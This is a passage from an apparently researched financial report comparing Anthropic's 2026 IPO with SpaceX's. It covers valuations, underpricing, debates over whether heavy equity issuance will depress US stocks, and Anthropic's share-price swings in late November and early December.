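The banks in both IPOs exercised their full 15% option to buy extra shares, so Anthropic's IPO was 8.5% larger than SpaceX's whether or not those shares are counted. It was also larger if the $1.96 billion that went to Anthropic's co-founders is excluded.

Anthropic might not have set the record if the banks had waited longer to use their option. Its shares fell below $83 on November 24, and the banks could then have bought some or all of the 147 million shares for less on the exchange, so Anthropic would have sold fewer new ones. If it had sold none of the extra shares, it would have raised $81.3 billion, and SpaceX would have kept the record by about $5 billion.

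Anthropic's private sale of shares to its suppliers shouldn't count toward the IPO record, since the public couldn't take part.

The 2019 IPO of Saudi Aramco, the oil company that held the record before SpaceX, has two totals for the same reason. The Daily Record gives $25.6 billion, and WNYC's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* gives $29.4 billion, which includes the extra shares. Anthropic raised more than three times as much on either measure.

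SpaceX keeps the other record that Davis Polk listed in June, for the highest valuation at an IPO. Even the highest valuation of Anthropic, $1.5 trillion, is below SpaceX's $1.77 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, Aramco's valuation was higher than both, at $1.71 trillion when it listed, or $2.21 trillion in 2026 dollars.

### The two companies side by side

SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation counts only shares that already existed, so it is comparable to Anthropic's $1.1 trillion valuation, not the $1.5 trillion in the headlines. On that basis, investors valued SpaceX at about 60% more than Anthropic. The offer prices, $135 for SpaceX and $83 for Anthropic, differ by about the same proportion because both companies happened to have about 13 billion existing shares.

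The different share counts also explain why newspapers disagreed about Anthropic's valuation after its first day of trading. At the closing price of $97.17, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) counted the existing shares, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) used the wider count and reported $1.75 trillion. The $1.3 trillion figure is the one comparable to SpaceX's $2.1 trillion.

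The table below uses existing shares for both companies.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of pricing | June 11, 2026 | November 18, 2026 |
| Money raised, with the option | $86.25 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Part of the company sold, with the option | 4.9% | about 8.5% |
| Revenue | $18.7 billion in 2025 | $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026 |
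| Net loss | $4.9 billion in 2025 | $104 billion in nine months, mostly revalued financing |
| Value divided by that revenue | about 94 | about 33 |
| First-day change | +19% | +17% |
| First fell below the offer price | 22nd trading day | 4th trading day |
| Close on December 4, compared with the offer price | −2% | +11% |
| Nasdaq Composite at the time | Four months before its October record | More than 11% below that record |

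**Part of the company sold.** Anthropic sold the larger part of itself. Its $81.3 billion is often set against the $1.5 trillion valuation:

$81.3 billion / $1.5 trillion = 5.4%

That makes Anthropic's sale look only a little larger than SpaceX's, which comes to 4.2% without the over-allotment option. But if only existing shares are counted, as they are for SpaceX, Anthropic's figure is 7.4%. Its over-allotment option raises that to about 8.5%, and the suppliers' shares raise it to nearly 11%.

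Neither company gave buyers much control. Musk kept 82.4% of the votes at SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE, an even larger share than Anthropic's co-founders hold.

**Revenue.** SpaceX was much more expensive for its size. Its revenue figure comes from Particle News (2026), a news aggregator that summarized the prospectus:

$1.77 trillion / $18.7 billion = about 94

For Anthropic, dividing by only nine months of revenue makes the multiple too high, because a full year would bring in more:

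$1.1 trillion / $33.2 billion = about 33

Even so, Anthropic's multiple is barely a third of SpaceX's. Annualizing Anthropic's third-quarter revenue lowers it to about 16. SpaceX's multiple is also somewhat too high, because its 2025 revenue was already out of date in June, but using newer revenue wouldn't close the gap. If SpaceX's revenue had grown by half by then, its multiple would still have been 63.

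Investors normally pay more for faster growth, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. But investors may have expected revenue from Starlink subscriptions to last longer than revenue from Claude. They may also have been paying for SpaceX projects that had earned nothing yet, such as data centers in orbit.

Comparing the net losses of Anthropic and SpaceX is almost useless, because accounting charges make up nearly all of Anthropic's. Anthropic's operating loss was 4% of its revenue, while SpaceX's net loss was 26% of its revenue. A net loss also includes items such as interest, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic was probably closer to breaking even than SpaceX had been in 2025.

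Banks charged Anthropic and SpaceX almost the same percentage fee. SpaceX's $575 million in commissions and costs was 0.67% of what it raised. The figures in Anthropic's final prospectus imply that its banks kept about $550 million of the first $81.3 billion, or 0.68%. Smaller US companies often pay around 7%, but few banks would turn down an IPO this large because the rate was low.

### Did they sell their shares too cheaply?

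When a stock jumps on its first day, people often say the company "left money on the table", because it could apparently have charged the buyers more. The usual measure is the first-day gain per share multiplied by the number of shares sold.

SpaceX: ($160.95 − $135) × 638.9 million = $16.6 billion

Anthropic: ($97.17 − $83) × 1.127 billion = $16.0 billion

Either sum is larger than almost any IPO ever held. Anthropic's suppliers, who paid $83 too, gained another $4.4 billion on paper that day.

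The criticism seems stronger against SpaceX. SpaceX named a single price instead of a range, so it gave up a common way of finding out what investors would pay, and its shares were 43% above that price after two days. Anthropic raised its price above the top of its range when the orders came in, but its first-day gain was still nearly as large.

But neither company could probably have sold its whole offering at the first day's closing price. The people who happened to be trading set that price, and a company selling hundreds of millions of shares also has to win over less eager buyers. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and were close to $97 about half an hour later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), so there were not many buyers at the opening price.

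Later prices also count against the criticism. SpaceX's first shareholders would have been down 17% by mid-July if they had paid $161 a share, and Anthropic's would have been down almost 16% within a week if they had paid $97. A company that expects to sell more shares later has good reason to avoid such early losses for its shareholders.

The $16 billion cost to SpaceX's existing owners was also small relative to the company's value. At its first closing price, SpaceX could have raised the same $86.25 billion by selling 536 million shares instead of 639 million. The extra 103 million shares are about 0.8% of the company. For Anthropic, the same calculation gives about 1.2%.

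### A different business in a different market

SpaceX had a kind of established business that Anthropic lacked. It launched rockets for paying customers, and Starlink, its satellite internet service, supplied most of its revenue and profit. A competitor would need years of launches to build a similar network, whereas many of Anthropic's customers could switch to an OpenAI model fairly quickly. SpaceX's multiple of 94 is therefore a poor guide to what investors should pay for an AI developer.

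SpaceX was also partly an AI business, because it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, earlier in 2026. WNYC counted its IPO as one of three huge AI-related listings planned at the time, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. SpaceX's shares fell in July partly because of worries about borrowing for AI infrastructure and rising interest rates, which also hurt CoreWeave in October. Investors can't buy the satellite business separately from the AI projects, so the share price doesn't show how much each is worth.

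SpaceX also listed in a much better market. Technology stocks were volatile in June, but the Nasdaq was still rising toward its October record. Anthropic priced its shares after six weeks of market losses, and they started trading on another bad day. Anthropic's first-day gain of 17% was therefore arguably a better result than SpaceX's 19%.

It is less clear whether the market also explains why Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price so much sooner. *Anthropic fällt nach nur 5 Tagen unter Ausgabepreis* (2026), a German report, remarked that even SpaceX's shares had stayed above their offer price longer. But SpaceX's shares had much further to fall, because they rose for another day before they started falling. Measured from the first day's close, the two declines were about the same size, though Anthropic's took three trading days and SpaceX's took a month. Part of Anthropic's decline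 was specific to the company. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* that its shares missed a broad rally in AI stocks the day before they dropped below $83.

By December 4, Anthropic had overtaken SpaceX in returns to IPO investors. Its shares closed that day at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). An investment of $1,000 at the offer price would have been worth about $1,107 in Anthropic and $978 in SpaceX. But Anthropic had been trading for only 11 days, and SpaceX's shares had not fallen below their offer price in their first 11 days either.

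## Can so much new stock push down share prices?

SpaceX and Anthropic sold about $180 billion of shares to the public between June and November 2026. Many of the buyers probably sold other stocks to raise the money. Some investors feared that the two IPOs, and the insider sales that would follow, could pull down the whole market.

In December 2025, O'Mahony wrote in the Irish Times column *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble* that the US market looked nothing like 1999. O'Mahony relied on Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, who argued that companies tend to issue shares when they think their stock is expensive and buy them back when they think it is cheap. Only one of the five largest US companies was issuing shares at the time, and O'Mahony concluded that comparisons with the dot-com boom wouldn't quite hold until that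 changed.

On October 10, 2026, The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) described Anthropic's plan to raise up to $100 billion as part of a trend that could bring too much stock to market. Three weeks later, the newspaper's *Is Anthropic’s $100bn IPO a warning sign for investors?* (2026) noted that people were often comparing the year with 1999, when there was a flood of new listings. Two days after Anthropic's debut, its *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) suggested that the surge in new shares could mean markets were overpriced.

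Too much stock and overpriced stock are different problems. If new shares lower prices because buyers must sell other holdings to pay for them, then a canceled IPO should support prices, and prices should fall when insiders become free to sell. But if companies are selling because prices are already too high, canceling an IPO leaves them too high.

### Net equity issuance since 2023

For the market as a whole, what counts is net equity issuance: the shares companies sell, minus those they buy back or retire. US companies had been buying back roughly $1 trillion of their own stock a year, enough to outweigh everything they sold. The Federal Reserve's figures for nonfinancial companies show the change:

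| Billions of dollars | Annual rate | Actual amount in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −602.9 | −602.9 |
| 2025 | −304.1 | −304.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 205.1 | about 51 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 612.8 | about 153 |

The figures for 2023 and 2026 come from International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026), and the 2025 figure from the June edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*.

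The Fed adjusts its quarterly figures for the season and states them as annual rates, meaning the amount companies would issue if they kept up the same pace for a year. Companies therefore issued about a quarter of the reported $612.8 billion in net new stock during the three months, though some news reports implied they issued all of it. SpaceX's IPO alone made up more than half of the actual amount. The Fed also revises the figures as better data comes in. In June it put the first quarter at $124.4 billion, well below its later estimate.

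This measure excludes banks and insurers. In the first quarter they and other financial companies were still buying back shares at an annual rate of about $250 billion, so US companies as a whole were probably still buying slightly more than they sold. The Fed's total for all issuers is much higher, at $1.8 trillion for that quarter, but it includes exchange-traded funds, which mostly repackage existing shares, so it isn't useful here.

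Lamont's own count, in Acadian's *The smart money is selling equity*, is much higher. He put net issuance at $2.4 trillion for the 12 months to November 12, 2026, or 3.1% of the market's value. But Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that $2.2 trillion of this is SpaceX, which Lamont counts at its full market value even though it sold less than 5% of its shares. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, compared with net buybacks of $69 billion in the previous 12 months.

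Lamont's method measures something different from the Fed's. When SpaceX listed, its whole value became part of the stock market, and over time public investors may have to own much of it. But they had to pay only $86 billion in June, and the Fed's method is better for judging how much money buyers needed that month.

Even the $192 billion came from a few companies. Lamont calculates that the "Magnificent Seven", very large technology companies including Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, issued a net $276 billion. If so, all other companies except SpaceX together bought back about $84 billion more stock than they sold. Alphabet, once the largest buyer of its own stock, planned to sell $85 billion of shares, and Meta planned to raise nearly $98 billion. These companies were mostly raising money for AI, as Anthropic was.

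Forecasters disagreed about how much more stock was coming. 董's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's June reporting, *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*, gives JPMorgan's forecast of $1.5 trillion of net new stock over two years, which would be the most since at least the late 1990s. Goldman Sachs expected net issuance of about zero in 2026. Both forecasts could be right only if most of the new stock arrives after 2026.

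### When insiders can sell

Of these issuance figures, only Lamont's includes sales by insiders, and only in a sense. When an employee sells shares after a lock-up ends, the company issues no new shares, but investors still have to buy the ones being sold. These sales could be large because both companies sold only a small fraction of their shares in their IPOs.

SpaceX lets its insiders sell their shares in stages. Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser, notes that some of the stages depend partly on how the stock performs. If the stock does badly, some insiders presumably have to wait, which would keep their shares off the market when buyers are scarce. A conventional lock-up ends for everyone on the same day, usually after about 180 days, regardless of how the stock has performed.

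The first large release came on August 6, when more than 911 million SpaceX shares became free to trade. The float more than doubled, yet the stock rose 6% that day. More releases follow into 2027, and one day's rise doesn't prove that the market can absorb them. Investors had known the August date for months, and insiders who are allowed to sell may decide not to.

Anthropic also let its staff sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*. If the other insiders wait the customary 180 days, they can start selling in mid-May 2027, around when OpenAI hopes to list. Goldman Sachs analysts warned in June 2026 that sales by employees and early investors would make 2027 the harder year, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

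### GMO's estimate of a 15% to 20% fall

The most alarming forecast comes from GMO, a Boston investment firm that manages more than $80 billion, which estimates that the extra supply of shares could push US stocks down 15% to 20% over 30 months. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, GMO's third-quarter letter to investors, Inker and Pease (2026) asked whether this growing supply, rather than fading demand for AI, could end the boom. GMO assumes that holders eventually sell about 40% of Anthropic and 35% of SpaceX, according to The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026).

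Using the valuations at which the two companies listed, those sales would come to about $1.2 trillion:

40% × $1.5 trillion = $600 billion

35% × $1.75 trillion = about $610 billion

This is roughly six or seven times what the two companies raised in their IPOs. The figure somewhat favors GMO's case, because the $1.5 trillion valuation uses the most inclusive count of Anthropic's shares. Based on existing shares alone, 40% of the company was worth about $440 billion.

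Still, $1.2 trillion is a manageable amount for the US market. If companies keep buying back $1 trillion of stock a year, they will buy about $2.5 trillion over the same 30 months, twice as much as these insiders would sell. The insiders' sales would amount to 1.7% of the whole market, which was worth around $72 trillion according to UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets*.

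GMO's forecast implies a loss many times larger:

15% to 20% of $72 trillion = $10.8 trillion to $14.4 trillion

So each dollar of shares that insiders sold would have to wipe about $9 to $12 off the value of the market.

Ben Inker, who helps run GMO's asset allocation, gave the reasoning on a podcast in October. 龙, in *GMO高管：股票超供和AI基建放缓，将共同引爆这轮AI泡沫*, reports his rule of thumb: for every 1% that newly listed companies add to the market's value, stocks return about four percentage points less that year than in a normal one. If the rule applies to the whole value of a newly listed company, and not just the part that changes hands, it produces almost exactly GMO's forecast:

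($1.75 trillion + $1.5 trillion) / $72 trillion = 4.5%

4.5 × 4 = 18 percentage points

This may be how GMO arrived at 15% to 20%, and Inker mentioned on the podcast a fall of 18%. But his rule gives a shortfall compared with a normal year's return. If stocks would otherwise have gained 8%, a shortfall of 18 points means a 10% loss.

The rule is also based on only a few years of heavy issuance, and those years had other problems, above all very high share prices. According to Inker, new listings added about 2.5% to 4% to the market's value in 1999 and 2000, and have never added more than 4% in a year. He expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to add 6% to 7.5% within about 12 months. Nobody can know whether a relationship that held at 2% also holds at 6%. OpenAI's delay has since spread the supply over a longer period than Inker assumed.

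Inker's estimate nearly halved in nine months. In January 2026 he said that each 1% of market value added by IPOs had historically lowered prices by about 7.5% over the following year, according to Oninvest. The two rules aren't quite the same, but a change that large means the estimate isn't precise. GMO also has a reputation for pessimism, and Oninvest's headline calls it a "perpetual bear".

GMO's worst case involves a collapse in demand for computing power as well as the supply of stock, and that collapse could happen even if no insider sold a share. Inker estimated that about half of AI computing power goes to training new models. If developers decided they had spent too much on training and cut that to a tenth, data centers would suddenly have far more capacity than customers needed. He thought stocks might then fall 35% to 50%.

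### Why a small sale might move the whole market

In standard finance theory, a new supply of stock should barely affect other share prices, because Anthropic's IPO doesn't change how much Coca-Cola or Walmart will earn. If their shares fell because funds were selling them to buy Anthropic, other investors would notice the bargain and buy.

Xavier Gabaix of Harvard and Ralph Koijen of the University of Chicago argue that too few investors are free to buy more stock when prices fall. Many funds, for example, have rules about how much of their money they keep in stocks.

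Suppose that funds own every share in a small market. They have $80 in stocks and $20 in cash, and their rules tell them to keep 80% of their money in stocks. A new company then sells them $1 of shares and spends the money elsewhere. The funds have $19 of cash left. For that to be 20% of their money, their stocks must be worth four times as much:

$19 × 4 = $76

The new shares account for about $1 of this $76, which leaves $75 for the old ones. The funds try to sell stocks to get back to 80%, but there are no other buyers, so prices fall until the old shares are worth that much. The $1 IPO has cost the owners of other stocks $5.

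Gabaix and Koijen found an effect of about this size in US data, even though real markets have many other buyers. The stock market's total value falls by about $5 for every dollar that leaves it, according to *1929年和2000年的一幕重演？*, a June 2026 Chinese report from 金融界. Gabaix told reporters that an IPO is neutral only if the money comes from outside the stock market, for example from bonds or foreign investors.

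Their estimate is high by the standards of economics, but it is only about half of what GMO's forecast requires. If insiders sold $1.2 trillion of shares and all the money left the market, stocks would lose about $6 trillion, or a little over 8%.

It also suggests that Anthropic's IPO did little to cause the fall selloff:

$93.5 billion × 5 = about $470 billion

That is 0.65% of the market's value. By November 30 the S&P 500 was about 8% below its October record, so the IPO could explain less than a tenth of the decline even if every buyer had sold other stocks to pay for it. Some funds may have started selling weeks earlier to have cash ready, which would fit the timing. But most of the selloff must have had other causes, perhaps higher interest rates and doubts about AI spending. The $26 billion that Anthropic raised from its suppliers probably had even less effect, because those companies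 could pay with their own cash instead of selling stocks.

An IPO may push down some stocks much more than others. Matías Braun and Borja Larrain studied 254 IPOs in emerging markets in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (2009). In the month of an IPO, stocks that usually moved with the new one fell more than other stocks. A fund that buys shares in a newly listed bank, for example, has less reason to keep all its other bank shares. The effect was stronger when the IPO was large and when the country's market was less open to foreign investors.

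By that logic, Anthropic's IPO should have hurt other AI stocks most. AI stocks did drop the most that fall, but we would expect that under every other explanation for the selloff too. The effect was probably weaker than in the countries Braun and Larrain studied, because the US market is very open to foreign investors and Anthropic's IPO was worth only 0.13% of it. Amazon and Google, two of the most obvious alternatives to Anthropic, also gain when its shares rise, because they own nearly 15% and about 14% of the company.

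Cambridge Associates thought that the market could absorb the giant IPOs without much disruption, but that they might temporarily crowd out smaller offerings, as some companies reportedly feared in the fall of 2026. This could happen even if share prices didn't drop.

### Who will buy the shares?

Investors knew about most of this supply well in advance. SpaceX published its lock-up schedule, Anthropic announced its plans on June 1, and the Nasdaq still rose to a record in October. If investors expect insider sales to push prices down in May, they can sell in December, so prices should reflect the insider sales before they happen.

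This is a good argument against a sudden crash on the day a lock-up ends, but a weaker one against a gradual decline. Investors know how many shares insiders may sell, but not how many they will. Gabaix and Koijen would add that many funds can't act on a forecast because they have to stay invested in stocks whatever they expect. In Braun and Larrain's study, prices reacted in the month of the IPO even though investors must have known it was coming.

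Another common reply is that many index funds have to buy more of a company's shares, whatever the price, as insiders sell and the float grows. This guarantees Anthropic some buyers but doesn't help the rest of the market. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) points out in *SpaceX, OpenAI & Anthropic IPOs* that index funds have to sell shares of the large companies they already own to make room for new ones. Their buying doesn't reliably support the new stock either, since SpaceX fell after joining the Nasdaq 100.

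New money would help more. In June, Americans held almost $7.9 trillion in money market funds, low-risk funds that people use much like savings accounts. A sixth of that would pay for all the shares in GMO's forecast. But people often keep money there because they don't want to risk it, and by November they had less reason to move it. Professional investors were becoming more cautious too. In Bank of America's November survey, the net share of fund managers holding more technology stock than usual fell from 37% to 12%, the biggest one-month drop since 2006, according to Lichtenberg.

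The best reply may be that much of the money will return to the stock market. An employee with most of her wealth in Anthropic shares has good reason to sell some and buy an index fund. The buyers of her shares may have sold other stocks to pay for them, but she buys those stocks through the fund. In the example above, the funds would get their dollar back and most of the damage would disappear. Venture capital funds likewise return money to pension funds and universities, which invest part of it in stocks.

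Some of the money from share sales won't return to the stock market. Insiders will pay taxes, buy houses and give money away, and Anthropic will spend most of the money from its IPO on computing power. But GMO's forecast and the $6 trillion calculation are both too high if insiders reinvest a large part of what they receive.

UBS was also relaxed about the amount of new stock. It expected issuance to set a record in dollars but to be only slightly above its long-term average as a share of the market, because the market has grown so much. It thought the net supply of shares could still shrink if companies kept buying back stock. The Fed's second-quarter figures make that look less likely, though the full year could still turn out differently.

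Deutsche Bank's strategists found that stocks usually did very well during earlier waves of IPOs. They concluded that good markets cause IPOs and that issuance has "little contemporaneous impact" on prices, according to Advisor Perspectives. The first conclusion weakens the case for the second, because if companies list when prices are rising and pull out when prices fall, as Firmus did, IPO waves would coincide with good markets even if the new shares were holding prices back.

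### Are companies selling because prices are too high?

Lamont worries less about the new shares than about why companies are selling them. "It's a symptom of overpricing," he said of the wave of issuance, and he sees similar waves in 1999, 2007 and 2021. In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, he argues that asking executives whether their stock is overvalued is pointless, because they nearly always say it is cheap, and that it is better to look at whether they are buying or selling it.

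In January 2026 Lamont still thought there was no AI bubble. He looks for four signs: high prices, a widespread belief in a bubble, new money flowing in, and companies issuing stock. At the time, only the last was missing. In November he told Fortune that he now saw all four and put the chance that US stocks were already in an AI bubble at 70%.

Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler provided some of the best evidence for this view in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000). For each year from 1928 to 1997, they calculated what proportion of the money US companies raised came from shares rather than debt. When that proportion was high, the stock market tended to do badly the next year, and sometimes the measure predicted a loss. Baker, now a professor at Harvard Business School, pointed out in June 2026 that the two best-known records for equity issuance came in 1929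 and 2000, just before the market crashed.

But heavy issuance can look like a better signal in hindsight than it was at the time. Suppose companies know nothing about the future and sell more stock as prices rise. Issuance will then be highest near the top of every boom, because companies stop selling once prices fall. Past data will show heavy issuance just before each crash, even though investors at the time couldn't have known which record level of issuance would be the last.

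Jay Ritter told Goldman Sachs that heavy issuance does predict low returns, but that like most indicators, "it works about 52% of the time." BCA Research's Noah Weisberger studied about 12,000 IPOs over 40 years and found a similarly weak relationship. In the 12 months after very large IPOs, the S&P 500 typically gained 8%, which is less than usual. It fell in about one case in five, but US stocks have fallen in roughly one year in four over the long run.

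The events of 2021 and 2022 offer support for both sides. Companies sold large amounts of stock in 2021, yet the S&P 500 rose 27% that year, according to 金融界's *科技巨头掀起融资狂潮！华尔街开始担忧* (2026). An investor who sold at the first sign of heavy issuance would have missed that gain. But the value of listed US nonfinancial companies then fell 24%, from $44.8 trillion at the end of 2021 to $34.1 trillion a year later, as FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Public Corporate Equities; Liability* (2026) shows.

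The AI boom also gives companies an ordinary reason to sell shares, because data centers are expensive. Lamont asked whether companies were selling because the market was overpriced or because they needed money for AI. When Fortune asked which he believed, he said, "I'm not sure. Could be both."

Baker and Wurgler designed their measure partly for this problem. A company that only needs money can borrow it, so a shift from debt to shares is better evidence that companies think their stock is overpriced than the amount of stock alone. In Acadian's *Bubble Watch, Part 3*, written in late 2025, Lamont noted that some technology companies were borrowing while they bought back stock, as companies do when they think their shares are cheap. In 2026 Alphabet and Meta began to sell shares instead, which supports his change of mind. But the AI industry was still borrowing enormous sums, so 2026 may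 look less extreme on Baker and Wurgler's measure than on Lamont's. And a company whose lenders want 16%, as CoreWeave's did, may sell shares because debt is too expensive, even if it thinks its stock is cheap.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic sold stock because it was overpriced. Its co-founders kept most of their shares, which suggests they did not think the price was absurd, and the company needed money to pay large bills. But it enlarged the sale when investors offered a higher price, as Lamont would expect a smart seller to do.

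Lamont admits that one company is "not enough" to make a wave of issuance, and SpaceX accounts for more than nine-tenths of his total. Anthropic's IPO will add to that total, and Acadian expected it to push net issuance, as a share of the market's value, above the 2021 peak. But the increase depends largely on Lamont's decision to count a company's whole value even when only a small part of the company is for sale.

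Lamont told Fortune that he would be more certain of a bubble if Anthropic's IPO succeeded and a wave of smaller ones followed, perhaps five a week. The SEC counted about eight IPOs a week in the first half of 2026, but many of those companies were tiny, and Lamont presumably has larger ones in mind. In the fall, investors instead refused to pay the price Oura wanted, and the owners of several AI infrastructure companies decided not to attempt IPOs. In a bubble like that of 1999, investors would have bought nearly all of these stocks. Their reluctance could mean that there was no such bubble, or that it was already ending, since dot-com IPOs also largely stopped once prices began to fall.

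## What happened to Anthropic's shares and to other IPOs after the debut?

Anthropic's shares lost all of their first-day gain within four trading days and regained it over the next three. By December 3 they were about 44% above the $83 offer price. Most companies that had postponed their own listings had not had time to act on either the fall or the recovery.

### The share price from November 19 to December 3

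| 2026 | Anthropic share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, open | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, close | about $88.30 | +6% |
| November 23, close | about $87.60 | +6% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| November 27, close | $91.88 | +11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 2, close | $111.78 | +35% |
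| December 3, close | $119.68 | +44% |

The closing prices for November 20, 23 and 27 are calculated from the daily percentage changes in press reports. *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) gives about $86 for November 20, but that was a late-morning price. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports that the shares ended that day down 9.1%. The shares traded as high as $115.10 on their first day and as low as $73.85 the following week, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026).

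The latest prices are less certain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives the December 3 close, but the article's timestamp is about three hours before trading ended, so $119.68 may be a midday price. EconoTimes has also given $91.88 as the close on December 4. That would mean a fall of 23% in one day, and it is exactly the price at which the shares had closed on November 27:

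$106.45 / 1.1586 = $91.88

The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) doesn't list Anthropic among the day's big losers in AI stocks, which fell between 8% and 12%. The $91.88 that EconoTimes reported is most likely an old price. If so, an investor who put $1,000 into the IPO had well over $1,300 in early December, rather than $1,107.

Reported market values still depend on which shares are counted. On the widest count, Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). At $119.68 a share, it was worth about $2.2 trillion on that count, or about $1.6 trillion counting only existing shares. So two weeks after it sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic had passed the $2 trillion that investors expected in August, on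 the widest count.

### Who gained and who lost

| Bought at | At the November 24 midday low of about $76 | At the November 24 close | On December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | −8% | −1% | +44% |
| First trade, $111.50 | −32% | −27% | +7% |
| First close, $97.17 | −22% | −16% | +23% |

Investors who received shares in the IPO were never down much, even on November 24. People who had bought on the exchange, especially in the first few minutes of trading, took most of the losses that day.

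Small investors were in both groups, because Anthropic had set aside shares for them in the IPO. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reports that small investors rushed to buy at the debut, but that most Vanguard clients who choose their own investments stayed out. Among professional investors, Cathie Wood's firm ARK bought $90.8 million of shares, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

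*Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports from a company filing that co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. Selling at $83 looked like a good decision for a few days, but at the December 3 price each would have received more than $400 million. Moadel notes that pessimists also pointed to a $75 million sale by the chief financial officer, though it may only have been a way to spread risk.

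### Could the banks have stopped the fall?

Banks don't like to see a stock fall below the price their clients just paid for it, and US rules give them a few ways to slow the fall. They usually buy back the extra shares they sold in the IPO. They can also place an open bid for shares at or below the offer price, as long as they disclose it, but then they risk their own money. The lead bank can also take back the commission on shares that a broker's clients sell right away, which gives brokers a reason to discourage quick sales.

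By November 24 the banks could no longer get the 147 million extra shares by buying them on the exchange, because they had already taken all of them from the company, as Anthropic had announced. Buying them on the exchange might have slowed the fall in the share price without ending it. About 118 million Anthropic shares changed hands on December 3, so the banks' purchases would have equaled roughly a day and a quarter of trading.

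Neither Reuters nor Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) mentions any support from the banks that day. The banks may have bought some shares quietly, especially if they had sold more than the option covered, but the price record shows no sign of anyone buying to keep the price at $83.

### Why the shares fell

Most of the decline in Anthropic's shares on the first two days was due to the fall in the wider market. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% on November 19, according to EconoTimes, and 5.3% on November 20. The S&P 500 had its worst week in more than 18 months. More than half of the drop in Anthropic's shares between their first close and the November 24 close came on November 20.

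The rest of the decline came while most other AI stocks were rising. On Monday, November 23, Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares rose about 30%, but Anthropic's fell about 1%. On Tuesday most big AI stocks rose again, according to a CNBC report cited by Inquisitr, although Nvidia lost some of its gain. Anthropic had fallen 13% by around midday.

Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said investors were adding "risk to other names", meaning that they were selling or ignoring Anthropic to buy AI stocks that had become cheaper during the selloff. This explanation fits both days well, though Ives gave no figures to support it.

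Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters that the IPO had probably been overpriced, like most IPOs, and that the market was now finding the real price. That seems fair for the $111.50 opening price but is harder to believe of the $83 offer price, since investors were paying more than $106 the following Monday.

Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX gave a third explanation, that Anthropic might develop more slowly if fewer data centers are built. This is a real risk, but investors had known about it since the midterm elections, two weeks before they agreed to pay $83, so it can't easily explain a sudden drop on November 24.

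Options traders were divided too. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, and a call option the right to buy them. By noon on November 24, traders had exchanged almost 300,000 puts on Anthropic and about 200,000 calls. One trader paid $7.5 million for the right to sell about 1.1 million shares at $75 until mid-December, a bet that pays off only if the price falls below about $68. Another paid $2.2 million for the right to buy 300,000 shares at $85 until January 15. At the December 3 price, using that right would have brought in $10.4 million:

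($119.68 − $85) × 300,000 = $10.4 million

Option prices that day implied a volatility of 96% a year. With about 252 trading days in a year, that corresponds to a typical daily move of about 6%:

96% / √252 = 6.0%

Anthropic's shares were unusually volatile for a company worth more than $1 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Dario Amodei in October that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. She was right about volatility, at least in Anthropic's own shares.

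### Why they recovered

Anthropic's share price rose slightly on November 25 and jumped after Thanksgiving. The first big gain was 10.98% on November 27, when the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). On the next trading day, Anthropic gained another 15.9% and the Nasdaq 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

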